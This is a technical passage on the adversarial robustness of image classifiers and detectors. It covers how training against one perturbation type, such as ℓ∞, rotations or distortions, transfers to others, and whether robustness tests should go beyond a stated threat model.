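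Some of the remaining loss in accuracy does not come from the data. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at its edges, so a model could use them to choose between networks specialised for each attack. That would give an average accuracy of about 77% under the two attacks, compared with 73.0% from training on the average of both. Tramèr and Boneh note that the gap may indicate a limitation of adversarial training.

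An attacker can also combine perturbation types, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the ℓ∞ budget. Mixing two norms doesn't help against a linear classifier. With weights (4, −2, 1, 1), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 lowers the score by 1.6 and an ℓ1 budget of 0.3 lowers it by 1.2. Half of each lowers it by 1.4, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone. This result doesn't extend to rotations. On the CIFAR-10 network trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image, mixing rotations with ℓ∞ changes cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 cut it from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh read this last result as agreeing with the linear prediction, although the mixtures caused errors on some images that neither attack alone had.

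Even the worst case over a list of perturbation types can therefore overstate robustness against someone who mixes them.

#### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Wang and colleagues studied 21 attack types. Three were bounded by the usual norms, and most of the others were visible distortions such as fog, snow, blur, JPEG compression and swirls. The team took an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it on one attack type for three more epochs, and measured how its accuracy changed under the others.

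Training on norm-limited perturbations improved robustness to most of the distortions, but training on most of the distortions reduced robustness to norm-limited perturbations. The changes in accuracy across all the pairs compared added up to a net loss. Training on the "pixel" distortion even reduced robustness to that same distortion. Every run started from an ℓ∞-robust network, so norm robustness had more room to decrease, which may explain some of the asymmetry.

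In malware detectors, too, training against one attack may not protect against another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested this with PGD and MalGuise, an attack that searches through possible modifications of a program. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training that worked against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise, even with four times the perturbation budget. The paper concludes that robustness depends on both the model and the threat.

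Training on a wider variety of attacks can help against attacks that aren't in the training set. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained fake-image detectors on several attacks, leaving one out, and found some protection against the omitted attack. How much the training helped depended heavily on how closely its conditions matched those of the test.

Talluri also summarises a broader benchmark, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. But the worst case is at least as bad as the result at the highest strength, so it depends as much on the range of strengths tested as on the models.

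#### A phishing detector

Real attackers have already used changes outside the usual norms. The NIST taxonomy reports a case in which attackers cropped, masked and blurred images to target a phishing detector. None of these changes requires a gradient or any access to the model.

An ℓ∞ test at 8/255 would have been a poor guide to these attacks. Masking a logo replaces a block of pixels, which is a small change in ℓ0 but usually a very large one in ℓ∞. Cropping can move the whole image, like the shifts that reduced the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 9%. Blurring changes pixel values most at sharp edges, including those of letters.

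### Should a test go beyond the threat model?

A threat model defines what an attacker can do and which changes a system must withstand. Some researchers would test a defence only against the perturbation types in its threat model.

Other researchers had described the weakness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh call this somewhat unfair, because the network resists the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained to resist, and the theorem suggests that its weakness to other types may be unavoidable. A rule that every defence must withstand every perturbation type could therefore be impossible to satisfy. It would also push developers to give up accuracy they need for protection against changes that nobody will make. The attacker on the PDF detector, for instance, could not remove keywords, so the detector does not need to resist their removal.

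The PDF example works because its limits come from what the attacker could actually do to a file. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is instead a convention, which researchers use because it is easy to state and to compare across papers. The people who attacked the phishing detector had no reason to stay within it. A good result under a conventional threat model therefore doesn't show whether the system would withstand ordinary cropping of the image.

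Testing a model against more perturbation types is also much easier than making it resist them, because testing requires no retraining and doesn't reduce accuracy. A poor result under ℓ1 doesn't invalidate a good one under ℓ∞, but it does stop readers from taking the ℓ∞ figure as a general measure of robustness. A developer can keep the pass mark for the named types and publish the other results next to it, with the budget for each, provided that the attacks are strong enough in every norm. On MNIST, a careless second test would have produced a figure of 78.1% when the true figure was at most 14.0%.
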